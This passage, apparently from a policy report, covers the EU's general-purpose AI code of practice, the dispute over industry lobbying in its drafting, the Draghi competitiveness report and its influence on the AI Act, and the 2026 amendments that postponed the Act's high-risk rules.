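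On 25 March, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen that this was "dangerous, undemocratic" and not what they had agreed. Five of them, Benifei, Hahn, Lagodinsky, Van Sparrentak and Voss, had also signed the July letter. In 2024 they had worried about who would take part, but now they objected that a voluntary code was rewriting a binding law.

They had a fair point about the text, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. After meeting the AI Office's experts, Benifei told Meyer there was "space for improvement". A spokesperson said the Commission would reserve its position until the final draft.

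The Commission received the final version on 10 July, after the May deadline had passed. It has three chapters containing 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter asks providers, among other things, to respect opt-outs when they collect material from the web, but following it does not guarantee compliance with EU copyright law. The longest chapter, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk, and its drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at any time. Those companies must set risk thresholds in advance, test their models against them and report to the AI Office.

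Benifei said the providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the code. He, Voss and three other MEPs also complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and of weaker provisions on risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In a letter Voss posted online, the group said the code still narrowed the law.

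Twenty-six companies signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By the end of July, Meta was the only large American technology company to have refused (Kroet, *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). On 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the member states' AI Board published their findings that the code was adequate.

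### The dispute over industry influence

The seven MEPs had feared that providers would write the code alone. That didn't happen, and in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". But three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the text.

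Google was right that providers were outnumbered. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported list for the provider workshops, so there were probably a little over 30 providers, compared with some 350 other organisations. But 13 people drafted the code and nobody voted on it, so the chance to explain a problem to the drafters and answer their questions mattered more than the number of organisations in the plenary.

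The providers had a clear advantage here. Other participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat, so they responded to speakers with emojis, according to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19. The two campaign groups' sources said the other participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

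The Commission denied any "structural favouring". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call, which had announced separate workshops for providers. A better defence would have been that the difference was deliberate. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". Providers also know most about how their models work. These reasons justify the separate workshops but not the decision to withhold the minutes.

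The best evidence that the access changed the code is that Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, for making large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did so. On copyright, the second draft would have required "due diligence" on data obtained from others. The industry paper proposed "reasonable efforts" instead, and the third draft used that phrase.

The companies got changes they had asked for, but the workshops may not have been the reason. Google and Microsoft had sent their papers on discrimination to member states' governments, which they could have done under any drafting procedure. The American government was also pressing the EU to soften the code, and the Commission had made competitiveness a priority. The drafters may also have found some of the objections convincing. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final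 text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began". Google still had concerns, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted.

The campaign groups also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the largest technology companies were paying members of CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments, which was a smaller role than reports had described in summer 2024, though summaries can still affect what busy drafters notice. Table.Media's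 *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups took their complaint in June 2025 to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

The providers' greatest advantage was that the code was voluntary and needed their signatures, which they could threaten to withhold, as Meta's chief lobbyist did in early 2025. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" without those signatures. The representative thought the drafters would not give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

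## The Draghi report and the turn towards competitiveness

In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked Mario Draghi to report on Europe's future competitiveness, according to Lawfare. Draghi had run the European Central Bank during the euro crisis and was later Italy's prime minister, so national governments were likely to pay attention. The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), usually called the Draghi report, came out on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Part A sets out a strategy, and Part B covers individual industries and policies in more than 300 pages.

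### The gap in technology and money

EU labour productivity has fallen from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80%. Draghi attributes most of this decline to digital technology. Excluding the tech sector, he writes, EU productivity has grown roughly as fast as America's over the past twenty years. He sees AI as a chance for Europe to catch up after largely missing the internet boom, though his figures show that it is starting from far behind.

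| Measure in the Draghi report | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of global funding for AI start-ups | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Share of all venture capital funds raised worldwide | 5% | 52% | 40% |
| Foundation models developed since 2017 | 12% at most | 73% | 15% |

Only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030. Three American companies held about 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European operator had 2%.

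Draghi attributes the shortage of investment first to the EU's fragmented market. A start-up that wants to sell across the EU has to deal with different national rules, taxes and procurement systems. It can expect to grow more slowly than an American rival, so it needs less capital, and investors find fewer projects worth funding. The most ambitious founders go to the United States for money and customers. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

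To close the gap, Draghi wants an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4% to 4.7% of the EU's GDP. The Marshall Plan was worth 1% to 2% of recipients' GDP a year. The money would have to pay for clean energy and defence as well as AI. Private investors would provide most of it, but Draghi also asks for public support and some joint EU borrowing.

Europe was better placed in computing power, with three of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, though mostly scientists used them. Draghi proposed an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act" to expand these machines and open them further to companies. Public centres could give start-ups free computing time in exchange for share options or royalties. The EU had already changed its rules to let the supercomputers form the core of a network of "AI factories" for start-ups. But in October 2024 the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024)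 pointed out that the supercomputers' €7 billion budget for 2021–2027 had not grown.

### What Draghi wrote about the AI Act

The AI Act takes up very little of the report. In Part A it is an example in a paragraph about regulation, where Draghi cites around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators. Cullen International, the research firm that did the counting, describes these regulators in its *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) as agencies overseeing digital networks, so the figure isn't a count of AI regulators.

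In that paragraph, Draghi complains that many EU laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harm that might come later. He cites the extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". This is accurate but a weak criticism, because a threshold for the most advanced models would be useless if none of them exceeded it. The duties also fall on companies that can afford enormous training runs, whereas Draghi worries mainly about young firms.

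Part B makes a better argument. Draghi calls the ambitions of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "commendable", but warns that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI. The GDPR lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and national authorities, 16 of them in Germany alone, enforce it inconsistently. A company selling software that scores loan applicants has to justify its use of personal data under the GDPR and document its training data under the AI Act, perhaps to different authorities.

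The report cites research finding that the GDPR led EU companies to store 26% less data than comparable American ones. The chapter on AI has no similar estimate for the AI Act, which was too new for its effects to be measured.

Draghi sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between strict safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment, though he wants the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". In the European Commission's Part B, his proposals are fairly modest:

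- apply the GDPR in the same way everywhere, with simpler rules for small firms
- remove its overlaps with the AI Act
- align the national "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision
- review the main AI laws quickly and regularly, for example every three years

Repealing the AI Act is not among these proposals, and neither is postponing its high-risk rules.

### The debate in autumn 2024

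Much of the public argument was blunter than the report itself. ANSA (2024) reported three days after publication that Draghi had directed his sharpest criticism at the GDPR and the AI Act. *Balancing EU Digital Regulation*, a post on the technology lobby group CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, cited the report and claimed that parts of the AI Act were "already stifling" European innovation, though Draghi had written only that complexity "can undermine" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the same page of Part B in its comments on the code of practice, whose drafting began that month.

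On 19 September the heads of Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and other companies published an open letter coordinated by Meta, according to Ericsson's *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024). They wrote that Europe was becoming less competitive and risked missing out on AI because of "inconsistent regulatory decision making". The signatories wanted faster and more consistent decisions about using Europeans' data to train models. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said the letter was "not meant to challenge the newly enacted EU AI Act". *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* (Meyer, 2024) reports that even Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner who has fought Meta for years, agreed that regulators should be more consistent.

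Other companies were preparing to comply. Kreab's *EU Insight, 27 September 2024* (2024) reported that more than 100 had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary promise to follow parts of the Act early.

The Commission was also changing its leadership. Breton resigned on 16 September, a week after the report came out, and accused von der Leyen of asking France, for personal reasons, to withdraw his nomination to the next Commission. There is little reason to connect his departure with Draghi. The next day von der Leyen proposed Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative MEP, as executive vice-president for technology, security and democracy. In the mission letter setting out Virkkunen's tasks, von der Leyen asked for an EU Cloud and AI Development Act, the name Draghi had used eight days earlier.

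The language of simplification is harder to trace to Draghi. He recommended a vice-president for simplification, but von der Leyen had promised one in July, before the report appeared. He was writing at her request, so either could have influenced the other. Officials were already promising restraint that September. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the Commission official Werner Stengg said, "There will be new regulation, but it will not be an avalanche."

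### Could the AI Act explain the gap?

The obvious reply to the AI Act's critics was that Europe's lag predated it. Draghi dated the start of the lag to the mid-1990s, and none of the Act's duties applied yet when he published his report. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund later argued that the Act was unlikely to explain the lag in any meaningful way because many of its provisions hadn't yet taken effect. In their study, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, they pointed instead to capital markets, energy costs, talent and access to computing power and data, much the same causes that Draghi listed.

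A law can discourage investment before it applies, because companies plan ahead. So the timing argument works well against claims about the existing gap but less well against Draghi's warning about the future. Interviews with companies are more useful for judging that warning. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that the Act itself was "not the main obstacle". Companies struggled most where it overlapped with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. That supports Draghi's complaint about overlap, but not a case for weaker protection. The study recommends simplifying through more precise rules rather than deregulation, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

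Defenders of the Act could also use Draghi's argument about fragmentation, since one EU regulation spares companies 27 separate national AI laws. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, wanted the new Commission to concentrate on turning its recent digital laws into a predictable rulebook and applying it consistently. Even the signatories of Meta's letter said that Europe's ability to compete on AI depended on its single market and shared rules, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europe to miss out on AI advances due to 'inconsistent' regulations*.

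But the GDPR was also a single regulation, and countries still applied it differently. The same could happen with the AI Act, because national authorities enforce most of it. Stengg proposed centralising more enforcement in Brussels, and the 2026 amendments partly did this by giving the AI Office more systems to supervise.

### From simplification to delay

During 2025 the argument moved from overlapping rules to when the Act's obligations should apply. In April the Commission published a plan for AI in which it promised to make the Act "workable" through templates and guidelines, according to Freshfields' *AI Continent Action Plan calls for simplification of EU data rules*. But on 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on obligations for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission was not open to a general delay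 at that point, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

Draghi took up part of the request on 16 September 2025, at a conference marking a year since his report. According to *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025), he said the high-risk rules should wait until people better understood their "drawbacks". He also called for radical simplification of the GDPR, which he said made data about 20% more expensive for European firms than for American ones. PYMNTS reported that von der Leyen said at the same event that simplification was the "top request" in every meeting with businesses, and that the Commission had presented six simplification packages in nine months.

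The digital package followed on 19 November. The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start applying once standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in case of delays. MEPs preferred fixed dates and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. They also added a ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The talks between Parliament and the member states then nearly failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's digest, Pieter Haeck of POLITICO reported that negotiators had parted without a deal, mainly because they disagreed over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted these products to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. Several member states and the centre-left refused. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's own coalition was divided, since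 the German Social Democrats had written to their MEPs urging them to oppose the cuts.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the conservative ECR group had announced it would abstain because the changes did not go far enough, so the abstentions do not necessarily indicate support for the original timetable. By contrast, the Greens and The Left objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the nudification ban.

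The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late.

### How much was Draghi's doing?

*Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough*, published by ECIPE, a think tank that favours open markets, credits Draghi's report with sparking much of the push to reform the EU's digital laws. That is plausible for simplification in general, because the report gave politicians a respected source for complaints that business groups had been making for years. It is less plausible for the delay, which the report hadn't proposed. Officials were already discussing it when Draghi came out in favour, and Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that his intervention added weight to those talks.

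The official reason for the delay was that the standards were late. Without them, each provider of a high-risk system would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general duties, such as those on accuracy, required. This problem would have existed without Draghi's report, and it was probably enough to justify some postponement. But the late standards don't explain why the centre-right wanted to take machinery and medical devices out of the Act's main requirements altogether.

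Industry lobbying is a better explanation, and companies had asked for a delay before Draghi did. Amnesty International has criticised large technology firms' influence on the package and notes that Amazon alone spends €7 million a year on lobbying in the EU. But the chief executives got only part of what they wanted in July 2025, as the postponement was shorter than two years and the duties for general-purpose models began on time that August.

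American pressure looks like a secondary cause of the delay. The United States had pressed the EU to soften the code of practice, and its government may well have welcomed any retreat on the AI Act. But the EU did not delay the general-purpose rules, which matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the hardest fight in 2026 was over products important to German industry.

Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) criticised the Commission's case for deregulation for lacking a rigorous analysis of what the proposed cuts would achieve and who might lose from them. Postponing the rules was also much cheaper than the rest of Draghi's programme. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* found that the EU had carried out only 11% of the nearly 400 recommendations in his report. At the anniversary conference, Draghi called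 for faster investment as well as simpler rules and said that Europe was in an even more difficult situation than a year before, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*.
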